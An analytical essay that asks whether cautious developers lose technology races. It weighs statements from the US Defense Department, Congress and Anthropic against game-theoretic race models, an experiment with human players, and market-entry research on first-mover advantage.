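# Does caution lose? The record of careful and hasty developers in war, in markets and in AI

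## What is the claim, and how can history test it?

People who oppose slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) for the sake of safety often argue that caution loses. They say a company or country that stops to test its systems loses the lead to a rival that does not stop, and the world ends up with the rival's less careful technology anyway. They apply the argument both to companies competing for customers and to states competing for military power. Nothing in the argument is specific to AI, so evidence from earlier arms races, product launches and industrial rivalries, which have often set careful actors against hasty ones, is also relevant.

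The strongest form of the argument has three steps. Safety work takes time, because engineers who run tests and fix the problems they find are not adding capability meanwhile. A developer that loses time falls behind, because its rivals keep moving. And it never catches up, because a lead helps the leader pull further ahead. In AI, a lead can grow in two ways. A better model brings in customers and investment, which pay for more computing power. It also helps its makers write the code and run the experiments for the next model, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. If that process runs fast enough, a lead of a few months could widen until no competitor can close it.

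This chain of reasoning can hold even if safety work is useful, because an excellent test can still ruin the company that runs it if a single rival skips it. But the conclusion depends on all three links. The first fails if a two-week test prevents a six-month setback, the second if a latecomer can copy the leader's design cheaply, and the third if the industry's lead changes hands every year.

### Who makes the claim

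The bluntest official statement of the claim comes from the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the department told its commanders to expect a long race in military AI in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, asked them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to behave as the people responsible for it intend. Hegseth does not define the word, so "imperfect alignment" could cover anything from a chatbot that misreads a request to a system that works against its operators.

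Hegseth wants new commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. The "blockers" he wants to eliminate include testing and evaluation, certification, data-sharing rules, contracting and hiring. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The press release for the strategy, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees research, as saying that "speed defines victory" in the AI era.

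Hegseth's argument behind the slogan is that units that use a system early can report its faults within days, and that developers can push updates faster than an enemy adapts. On this view, early use is a form of testing. That is plausible for faults that are small, visible and easy to reverse, but much less plausible for a fault that kills people the first time it appears or stays hidden until a crisis. The unclassified text contains no estimate of either of the two risks that Hegseth ranks.

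In Congress the claim is mostly about China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters on 15 September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development was out of the question "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He had made the same point on television two days earlier, while also asking for "guardrails", as Phifer (2026) reports in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. Johnson favours independent auditors and transparency, and he said that companies that want to slow down should do so. That is hard to reconcile with his warning about China, because if slowing down loses the United States its edge, it does so whether companies choose it or Congress orders it. His best reply is probably the one he gave on television, that Congress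 knows less than the companies about where to slow, but that is an argument about who should decide. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, records President Trump's statement of the third link that same month, the shortest version of it, that whoever wins with AI wins.

People who want more safety also make the claim. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe) is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is often discussed. It argues that when no law requires a new safety measure, only careful companies adopt it. Each new measure would then slow the careful companies but not the reckless ones. Since more capable companies also improve faster, the gap would grow until the careful ones were "virtually obsolete".

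The writer admits that the argument's weak spot is its premise that careful companies develop more slowly. An unsafe company might suffer a failure that leaves it behind its careful rival. Tests might become cheap, and business customers might prefer a supplier that does not leak their data. The writer also grants that the leading companies now have similar capabilities despite their different safety standards. The claim is therefore a forecast, from which the writer concludes that regulation should bind everyone.

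Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and presents itself as safety-minded, took a related position in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. If one developer paused alone, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company added that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Hegseth, the forum writer and Anthropic all fear what happens to the side that waits. Hegseth concludes that his department should wait less, while the other two want rules that make everybody careful at once.

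### Careful, slow, late and absent

These speakers do not all object to the same thing. A careful developer takes steps against failure, while a slow one takes a long time, for whatever reason. A firm that is late to market sells its product after a rival does, and an actor that refuses to compete does not build the technology at all. Developers often fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

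Hegseth's list of blockers, for example, includes delays in hiring and contracting, which slow a department without making any weapon safer. Removing them doesn't reduce safety. But the memorandum also lists tests and certification, which can make weapons safer. The order of entry doesn't show how careful a developer was, either. A first mover, the first firm to sell a new kind of product or the first armed force to field a new kind of weapon, may have tested thoroughly because it started early or paid for testing alongside development. A fast follower, a rival that enters soon afterwards and learns from the first mover's mistakes, may still be reckless.

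Johnson argues against a moratorium, which amounts to refusing to compete for a time. It is close to a truism that a country that stops building will fall behind one that continues, and this tells us little about a country that builds and tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on this difference in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training"; it means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He thinks companies could do this together without losing commercial advantage or the American lead. The second link of the chain concerns time lost relative to rivals, and nobody loses any if all the rivals slow equally, though it is uncertain whether they would. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected stopping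 or pausing as infeasible and undesirable, while still asking the industry to slow down.

The words "cautious" and "reckless" also need fixed meanings, or each side will define them to suit its own argument. A *protective step* is a test, design feature, rule or pause meant to prevent a failure or limit its harm. A *cautious actor* is a developer or user that accepts delay, cost or lower performance to reduce the chance or the harm of failure. A *reckless actor* skips a protective step whose value people knew, or could have known, at the time. An actor is not reckless merely for being fast or first, or for meeting a hazard that nobody could have foreseen. A firm can be cautious about one hazard and reckless about another in the same product.

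Caution can also enter at different stages. During development, a company decides what to test before release. At adoption, a buyer such as an army or a hospital decides whether the product is ready for its own purposes. During daily operation, operators decide how closely to watch the system and when to switch it off. The Pentagon memorandum mainly governs adoption and Anthropic's policy mainly governs development, so a model could undergo months of tests by its developer and then reach soldiers in 30 days with few tests of its military uses. Caution at one stage can also allow boldness at a later one. An army that tests a weapon thoroughly before buying it may be able to use it more boldly afterwards, and an observer who sees only the bold use will wrongly attribute the army's success to boldness alone.

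### Why cases mislead

It is easy to find stories in which the bold side won or lost, but most of them prove very little. The most common reason is *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a strategy only by the users who survived. Suppose 100 firms run a safety test and 100 skip it. All the firms that test survive and earn $5 million a year each. Of those that skip it, 90 go bankrupt and 10 earn $50 million each. Both strategies earn an average of $5 million across all the firms that tried them, but among the firms still in business, skipping the test looks ten times as profitable.

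Business advice often rests on this kind of sample. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had studied failures. They replied, "we haven't looked at failures, but that's because we're interested in success" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004). Readers do not correct for the omission. *When Survivorship Bias meets Superstitious Learning* describes an experiment in which people bet on whether university graduates or dropouts were more likely to succeed. Of those who had seen examples of successful graduates, 87% bet on graduates, compared with 32% of those who had seen examples of successful dropouts.

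Denrell went further in later work. He argues that where early success makes later success more likely, the very highest performers are not the most skilled on average, because extreme results reflect the strength of the feedback more than ability. This is a problem for the claim that caution loses, because its third link is that leads compound. The more strongly they compound, the more an early stroke of luck can decide a contest, and the less we can learn from the winner's habits.

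Hindsight distorts the record in the other direction. People call the same gamble reckless if it fails and bold if it succeeds. If skipping a check gives each launch a 2% chance of disaster, 49 out of 50 launches will go well on average, and each success will seem to show that the check was unnecessary. Over 35 such launches, the chance of at least one disaster is just over one half. A short run of good results is therefore weak evidence about the risk of rare, severe failures, and a single disaster does not by itself prove that anyone was reckless.

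Outcomes also have many causes. Industry, geography and allies affect who wins a war, as weapons do, and a firm may lead its market because of its price or its patents. Famous cases are also a biased sample, because people remember them for their moral. A ship that sinks after its owners ignored a warning becomes a parable, but a careful firm that fails while its hasty rival prospers rarely does, nor does a hasty firm that fails before anyone has heard of it. Adding more famous cases does not remove this bias, because people remember those for their moral too.

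### Four questions for any case

No set of questions turns a handful of cases into a controlled experiment. These four do at least make it harder to read a case whichever way one likes:

1. Which protective step did each side take or skip, and did people know its value then?
2. How much time or performance did the step cost?
3. Who won, and did taking or skipping the step contribute?
4. Who suffered the failures, and how badly?

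The first guards against hindsight by basing the judgement on what people could have known before the outcome. The second measures the *safety-performance trade-off*, the speed or capability that an actor gives up for each gain in safety. In AI, researchers use the term *alignment tax* for the capability, speed or money lost in making a system behave as intended. Either loss can be zero, or even negative if the safety step saves more time than it takes. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reports a version of this point from witnesses at a congressional hearing, who said that without public trust the United States risked curbing AI development through regulatory overreaction.

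Answering the third question requires a definition of winning. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) calls slowing down "painful self-sabotage" and names two ways to win the AI race: owning the freely downloadable models that everyone else builds on, or reaching superintelligence first. One country could do the first and another the second. The fourth question is separate from the third because an actor can gain from recklessness that leaves the world worse off. This can happen with *shared hazards*, dangers that fall on all rivals or on outsiders, so that whoever causes them bears only part of the loss.

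An invented case illustrates the questions. Two firms, Harrow and Pike, make battery packs for city buses. Harrow runs a fire test. Pike skips it and launches six months earlier. Two years later Pike has 60% of the market and Harrow 25%, and three buses with Pike's batteries have burned. Two commentators get these facts right but draw different conclusions. One concludes that Harrow lost the market because it ran the test, and the other that haste caused the fires.

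The test was standard in the trade and would have caught the fault behind the fires, so Pike was reckless by the definition above. The test accounted for three weeks of Harrow's six-month delay, and Harrow spent the rest waiting for a factory permit. Pike owed its market share to a low price, which came from a cheap supply of cells and had nothing to do with the test. The fires injured eleven passengers, and the cities paid for most of the damage. Pike won, but skipping the test did little to help it, and other people bore most of the harm. The lesson about winning would reverse if the test had taken the full six months and the cities had signed ten-year contracts with the first firm able to deliver. Harrow would then be a real case of caution losing, even though skipping the test still led to the fires.

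## When do models of a technology race say the careful side loses?

Economists and game theorists have turned the argument that caution loses into *race models*, mathematical games in which rivals choose between speed and safety while competing for a prize. Most of these models come down to one comparison. Suppose a developer is thinking of skipping a test. Let Δw be the amount by which skipping it raises the developer's chance of winning, and V the value of the prize. Let Δf be the amount by which skipping it raises the chance of a serious failure, and L the loss that the developer itself would bear in that failure, including any winnings it would forfeit. Less care pays when

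Δw × V > Δf × L

Suppose the prize is worth 100, and skipping the test adds 10 percentage points to the chance of winning and 5 points to the chance of failure. Skipping the test then adds 10 to the developer's expected gain. If the developer would lose 300 in a failure, skipping also adds 15 to its expected loss, so it runs the test. If two thirds of the same damage would fall on other people, the developer's added expected loss drops to 5 and it skips the test. Sharing the hazard thus encourages recklessness even though the technology is as dangerous as before.

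*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which a catastrophe would hit every player equally whether or not a given player had held back. Investment theory normally advises waiting when a mistake would cause large losses, but here the expected loss is the same whether a player waits or deploys, so it cancels out of the comparison. In the terms above, Δf is zero and any prize justifies haste. The result requires a developer to believe that its own restraint does nothing to prevent the catastrophe, which is a strong assumption for a company with few rivals, any of which could cause it.

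### Rivals who end up equally careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and some maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0. At e = 1, a rival's success is therefore as bad for a team as a disaster.

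In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. The cut also raises the chance that the team causes a disaster by ε/n, because the extra risk matters only if the team wins, which it does one time in n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if μ is at least en.

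When μ, which measures how much skill counts relative to skimping on safety, is 1, two bitter enemies (e = 1) settle at a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five bitter enemies, the safety level falls to one fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If μ is 2, two bitter enemies both choose complete safety, purely out of self-interest.

In all of these outcomes, the teams choose the same level of care, so no careful team loses to a careless one. Each wins one time in n, as it would if all were fully safe, so their shared skimping adds danger without improving any team's chance of winning. The teams stay at that level because one that took more care alone would win less often. With μ = 1, a fully safe team facing one rival at a safety level of one half would win only one race in eight.

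A team with a lead can take more precautions. When all the teams can see each other's capabilities, the most capable one always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. Between bitter enemies, where e is 1, a lead of 0.3 therefore gives a safety level of 0.3, and a lead of 1 gives complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger is always lowest when no team knows anything about capabilities, since a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety.

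Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, also finds that players end up equally careless, but for a different reason. In this model, every player enters a product in the contest, and the chance of a catastrophe depends only on the least restricted product. Any player with a more restricted product can loosen its restrictions to match without adding risk, so it does. In any pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which nobody chooses at random), all players therefore impose the same restrictions, even if they value victory differently. The player who values victory most determines how strict those shared restrictions can be.

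How much a careful player gives up depends on α, which measures how decisively the contest favours the stronger product. If one of two players accepts a product 5% weaker than its rival's, Polborn's formula gives it a 46% chance of winning when α is 3, but only 18% when α is 30. A higher α also raises the risk of catastrophe. If both players consider a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good, and risk rises in proportion to carelessness, the chance of catastrophe even in the safest equilibrium is about 7% when α is 3 and 42% when α is 30.

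### Laggards and crowds

Real rivals rarely start level. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model when a state that is behind will use a military technology before learning how to control its risks. In their model, the state holds back if hostility is moderate or if it is not very capable, and gambles if hostility is high and it is close to the leader's level. This fits the break-even condition, because cutting corners adds little to the chances of a state that is far behind (Δw is small) but might let a close pursuer win, and hostility towards the leader raises V. When hostility is high, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble.

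In models of a technology race, making a dangerous technology safer can also backfire when neither side is yet using its riskiest form. Suppose using it early adds 40 percentage points to a state's chance of winning a prize worth 30, an expected gain of 12. It also adds 15 points to the chance of a disaster in which the state would lose 100, an expected loss of 15, so the state waits. If engineers then cut the added risk to 10 points, the expected loss falls to 10. That is less than the gain, so the state deploys the technology, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 10%.

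The models differ on whether more competitors raise the risk of catastrophe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, they usually do. In Polborn's, when players don't value victory above survival, the risk is highest with two players. In the example with α at 30, going from two players to five lowers the chance of catastrophe from 42% to 32%. The risk falls because a small advantage is less likely to beat four rivals than one, while a catastrophe harms a player about as much however many others die.

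A year later Polborn and two co-authors reached the opposite conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share the industry's fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off once somebody reaches AGI. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

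In the same model, a careful firm does not always lose. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that firms may also hold back without a regulator. In its model, two firms choose their speed from moment to moment while safety research advances at a steady rate, and any disaster ends both firms' profits. Both pause if they are level with each other and only a little ahead of what safety research can handle, but both race if they are far ahead of it, even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

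### What a lone careful lab gives up

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on an AI race. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to use for making their AI more capable. When they race, they use 50% and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would use 0.06% and finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

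The gap arises because a racing lab needs a month's delay to remove far more danger than an industry acting as one would. The industry would lose only the interest on a later payoff, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month, so it would accept any month's delay that cuts the accumulated hazard by more than that. A racing lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates, which triples the threshold to 0.75%. Competition for the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, because a lab that delays alone loses some of its chance of winning to the other two. The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times the industry's threshold. An agreement that leaves each lab free to set its own speed, like the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, does not change this calculation.

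If only one lab cuts the share of its computing power spent on research to the 0.06% that the common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, or 27% of the reduction that the rule would bring. By Gan's formulas, the lone lab would finish some four years after its rivals, and its chance of the prize would drop from one in three to about 1%. Caution loses badly in this case, but a lab that spends so little on research has practically left the race. A lab that cut its share to 10% would finish about ten months late and keep a nearly one-in-five chance of the prize, but it would lower the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to 68%.

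These figures describe a scenario and do not estimate what real labs would do. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. He assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and set the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the model cannot show that competition drives real labs to this speed. If the danger at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. It is also uncertain how rivals respond to small acts of restraint. They slow down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is not.

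### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play such a race for money. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and their main regressions cover 338. Participants played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Players also received small payments every round, which were higher for Unsafe.

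Playing Unsafe put a player's own earnings at risk. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reruns the game with AI language models as players, says this rule made Unsafe "a genuine gamble" rather than a free speed advantage.

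Consider a race that happens to last ten rounds against a rival who always plays Safe and so finishes with 10 steps. Counting only the prize, a player can expect:

| Player's choices | Steps | Expected prize, 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Safe rounds | 10 (tie) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One Unsafe, nine Safe | 10.5 | 99 | 94 | 91 |
| Ten Unsafe rounds | 15 | 90 | 40 | 10 |

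One Unsafe round wins the race by half a step. The other nine add 4.5 steps that the player does not need and multiply the risk by ten. At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, a player who chooses Unsafe in all ten rounds wins the race but has a lower expected payoff than if it had taken no risks and tied. The round payments change the ranking only at a maximum risk of 10%, where ten Unsafe rounds have a slightly higher expected payoff than one. In this game, a player who is always careful therefore loses to one who is careful in nine rounds out of ten, but that advantage disappears if the rival answers the one Unsafe move with one of its own.

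When the maximum risk is 90%, a player can earn more on average by losing the race. Over nine rounds, the average length, a player who starts with Safe and then copies a rival who always plays Unsafe finishes half a step behind, faces no risk of a setback and collects 16.6 units. The winner would collect 118.4 units but has a 90% chance of losing them all, so its expected earnings are 11.8. Finishing second protects the copier only because, in this experiment, the winner's setback doesn't affect the loser's earnings.

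Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses: that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a person's appetite for risk in a separate gambling task would predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels, and 64% of the time at 10%, a condition the experimenters added later.

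Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players had roughly double the odds of choosing Unsafe after their rival had done so. The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions, and only barely (p = 0.048). The pattern did not hold among players who had just chosen Unsafe. Because these analyses were exploratory and each choice depended on everything that had happened before it, they show associations, not causes.

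Race winners had also played Unsafe more often than losers, but this is not evidence that haste wins, because the rules guaranteed it. Both players in a race play the same number of rounds, and a player moves further by choosing Unsafe than by choosing Safe, so anyone who wins outright must have chosen Unsafe more often. Since the experimenters made haste bring speed, the experiment shows only how people behave when it does.

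### Which assumptions do the work

Whether caution loses depends heavily on how much of the prize goes to the winner. In the ten-round example, a half-step lead raises a player's prize from 50 units to 100. Suppose the players instead divided the 100 units in proportion to their steps, with the setback still falling on whoever was ahead. Playing Unsafe for one round would then earn 51.2 units before accounting for risk. At a maximum risk of 60%, the expected prize would be 48.1 units, less than the 50 from playing Safe throughout, so the player would no longer gain from that Unsafe round.

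*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the same idea to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. In this version, firms promise in advance to give part of any enormous AI profits to good causes, which makes losing less painful. If every firm valued the donations as highly as its own profits, a pledge of half would raise the leader's safety level from 0.3 to 0.6 when its lead is 0.3. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive lengthens the race from 18 months to 29. If every lab published its findings immediately, so that nobody could get ahead, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, though real publications are later and less complete. Market data are needed to estimate how large the advantage of finishing first is in practice.

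Whether caution loses also depends on the length of the race. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model populations of developers who copy whichever strategy earns more. In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything else. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, everyone would be better off being safe once the chance of a setback exceeds one third, but safe behaviour spreads by itself only above 78%. Between those figures, unsafe developers take over and everyone is worse off. Below one third, unsafe behaviour is better for everyone, so enforcing caution would do harm. In a long race, the income from each round counts for more than the distant prize, and safe strategies prevail when the chance of a setback is 60%.

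The same model includes regulation as a chance that an unsafe developer is caught and loses that round's income. This penalty can be enough to discourage recklessness in a long race, but it does little in a short one, even if half of all unsafe moves are caught, because the developer can still win the final prize. A regulator who could take away the prize, for instance by keeping an unsafe product off the market, would discourage recklessness far more.

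All of these models assume a trade-off between safety and speed. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability, and Fernández Domingos and Han award an extra half step for Unsafe play. None of the models tests whether skipping a precaution saves time, and none includes the most ordinary harm from haste, a fault that puts a developer behind without ending the race. If each Unsafe round in the experiment also carried a chance f of a fault that takes d steps to fix, Unsafe play would be faster on average only if f × d were less than half a step. With a 10% chance of losing three steps, it would still gain ground, at 1.2 steps a round. With a 25% chance, it would advance only 0.75 steps a round and fall behind the careful player. Δw would then be negative, so no prize, however large, would make skipping the precaution worthwhile.

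Gan's model also assumes that a lab that slows its research uses the freed computing power to serve customers, but that the extra service adds nothing to the lab's payoff. If it did, the lab would lose less by slowing down than Gan's model implies, unless its customers left for whichever rival had the newest AI model.

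## Do the first companies into a market end up leading it?

Race models assume a prize for finishing first. Since the 1970s, marketing researchers have tried to measure that prize in real markets by recording the order in which firms entered and how each one fared. They do not record how careful each firm was, so their work tests only one step in the argument that caution loses, which is whether firms that enter later end up in a weaker position.

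### What surviving firms reported

Much of the early evidence came from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy), a large database of businesses. One informant in each business said whether it had been a pioneer, an early follower or a late entrant. Across the PIMS studies that Golder and Tellis reviewed in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), pioneers had an average market share of 29%. In one of these studies, of 371 consumer-goods businesses, early followers averaged 17% and late entrants 12%.

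A second database, ASSESSOR, produced similar estimates. Tellis and Golder grant that this agreement is impressive in *First to Market, First to Fail* (MIT Sloan Management Review), but both databases covered only firms still in business, which left them open to survivorship bias.

The wording of the PIMS survey added to the problem by letting a business call itself "one of the pioneers". Several rivals in the same market could therefore claim to be pioneers, and 52% of the businesses did. Success also distorts people's memory of who came first. Many people think of Apple as the pioneer of the personal computer, although MITS was selling one earlier.

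### Counting the firms that failed

Golder and Tellis reconstructed the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories from 450 articles and 125 books, looking for accounts written while each market was new. In the 1960s, for example, the financial press praised Howard Johnson's, a pioneer of restaurant franchising, rather than McDonald's as the great success story of the business.

They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell in a category, and counted it as a failure if it stopped selling there under its original brand name. They had enough information in 36 categories to compare the pioneer with the "early leader", the firm with the largest share when the category was starting to grow.

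| Categories | Pioneers: failed | Pioneers: average share | Pioneers: now lead | Early leaders: failed | Early leaders: average share | Early leaders: now lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 | 47% | 10% | 11% | 8% | 28% | 53% |
| 16 begun after the Second World War | 44% | 7% | 6% | 6% | 20% | 44% |
| 7 chosen for their famous pioneers | 29% | 21% | 29% | 14% | 42% | 71% |

Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years after in the post-war categories. The famous pioneers in the last row include Xerox and Polaroid, neither of which was first by Golder and Tellis's definition.

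The surveys overstated pioneers' market share partly because they left out the pioneers that had failed. Surviving pioneers had an average share of 19%, which falls to 10% when the failures are counted as zero. Survivorship bias therefore explains about half of the gap between 10% and the surveys' figure of roughly 30%. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mainly to firms that wrongly remembered themselves as first. The early leaders had an average share of 28%, almost exactly the same as self-described pioneers in PIMS, which suggests that many of those "pioneers" were successful followers.

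The table's comparison of pioneers with early leaders is unfair to pioneers. An early leader is by definition a firm that had already succeeded, and the table leaves out the many followers that never led anything. It is fairer to compare pioneers with brands picked at random. With about ten brands per category, a random brand would lead about 10% of the time, and pioneers led 11% of the time. The study is strong evidence against a large and lasting advantage from being first, but it does not show that the average follower does better.

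In *First Mover or Follower Advantage in a Dynamic Market*, Abel (1995) compared firms by order of entry in 52 consumer and industrial categories. Only 7.7% of first entrants still led, with an average share of 4.3%. Early followers were the most likely to dominate a market, late entrants somewhat less so and first entrants the least. But small newcomers were the most likely to pioneer a category and large incumbents the most likely to dominate it, so some of the followers' success may have come from their size rather than their timing.

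The definition of a market can also change the result. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines, nine years behind 3M. Lieberman and Montgomery, in *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), object that Xerox pioneered the plain-paper copier, which they regard as a separate market. Golder and Tellis had anticipated this objection, arguing that if researchers may divide markets finely enough, every leader becomes the pioneer of something and no evidence could count against the theory. Counting Xerox as a pioneer would raise the share of pioneers that lead from 11% to 14%. The share would change much more if many other categories needed the same correction.

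### Profits and survival

A large market share is worth little if it costs too much to hold. *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage* (Boulding and Christen, 2003) found that pioneers earned higher profits than later entrants for about 12 to 14 years and lower profits after that. Pioneers attracted more demand, but their costs were higher by an even larger margin. The profit lead could last if a pioneer combined patents, a strong market position and customers who learned little about the alternatives.

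For a pioneer, a dozen good years can still easily outweigh the bad ones that follow, because a firm that discounts future income at 10% a year values a dollar of profit in year 14 at 26 cents today. But the data came from PIMS, which leaves out the pioneers that failed before they had any good years.

Pioneers do better in studies of survival in industrial markets. In 167 American markets for industrial goods that opened between the 1960s and the 1980s, 66% of first entrants survived for ten years, compared with 48% of early followers. Part of this advantage came from the time pioneers spent without competitors. The gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 7 when survival is measured from the year the first rival arrived. Followers' chances of survival rose with a delay of up to about two years, then fell. But the sample includes only markets that lasted at least ten years, so it leaves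 out pioneers whose product idea failed altogether.

Many of these markets were also narrow, such as airport lights, where the pioneer was adapting a familiar product. Min's dissertation, *Order of market entry and survival risk*, separates such incremental products from really new ones. Pioneers of incremental products outlived their early followers, but pioneers of really new products did not. There were only 55 pioneers of really new products, so the comparison could have missed a modest advantage.

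More recently, researchers have mostly stopped asking whether being first is an advantage in general. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 2015 study by Suarez, Grodal and Gotsopoulos, who found that companies succeeded more reliably by entering during a certain window of opportunity than by entering first. In 2023 Cirik and Makadok proposed that researchers compare a pioneer not only with its followers but also with an estimate of how it would have done if it had waited, since the followers may have had different strengths all along. Lieberman, who helped to popularise the term "first-mover advantage", now thinks that first movers do not do well on balance, though he considers the problem of counting those that went out of business unsolved.

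### Why followers catch up

A pioneer has to find out what customers want and teach them to use a new kind of product, and its rivals can learn by watching. Lieberman and Montgomery cite research from the early 1980s in which imitators copied patented innovations for about 65% of the original cost, and copied 60% of them within four years. A follower can also wait to invest until the pioneer has shown whether a market exists, and by then the industry may have settled on a standard design.

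A pioneer's experience with a technology loses its value when the technology changes. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2016 study of European mobile operators in which the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Pioneers are often slow to respond to such changes because a better product would compete with the one they already sell.

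Copying alone is rarely enough to overtake a pioneer. Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi studied 13 brands in two categories of prescription drugs for *Late Mover Advantage* (1998). Late entrants that offered something new grew faster than the pioneer and had more repeat purchases, while those that offered nothing new had fewer repeat purchases than the pioneer and got less from their marketing. The ulcer drug Zantac entered late, with fewer side effects than the category's pioneer, and became the world's best-selling prescription medicine, according to Kellogg Insight's *The Second-Mover Advantage* (2013).

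Zantac, the later product, was also safer in at least one respect, but the large samples don't include data on safety. In an article for MarketingProfs, Tellis and Golder write that the rush to be first often leads companies to launch flawed products, but their 1993 tables report exits and market shares, not flaws. The entry studies show that a firm can enter a market several years late and still win, but they can't show that it wins more often if it uses those years to make its product safer.

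### Which advantages apply to AI services

Lieberman and Montgomery argue that a pioneer can keep its lead only if at least one of four things protects it: technology that others cannot copy, control of scarce resources, the expense or trouble customers face in switching, or network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. They expect even these to offer little lasting protection where the technology and the market both change fast, as they do in AI.

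AI companies have trouble keeping their technology to themselves. A rival can question a leading model many thousands of times and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its Claude models through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One of the three companies, Moonshot AI, released a model in July 2026 that ranked third on a widely used index of AI capability. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied the accusation.

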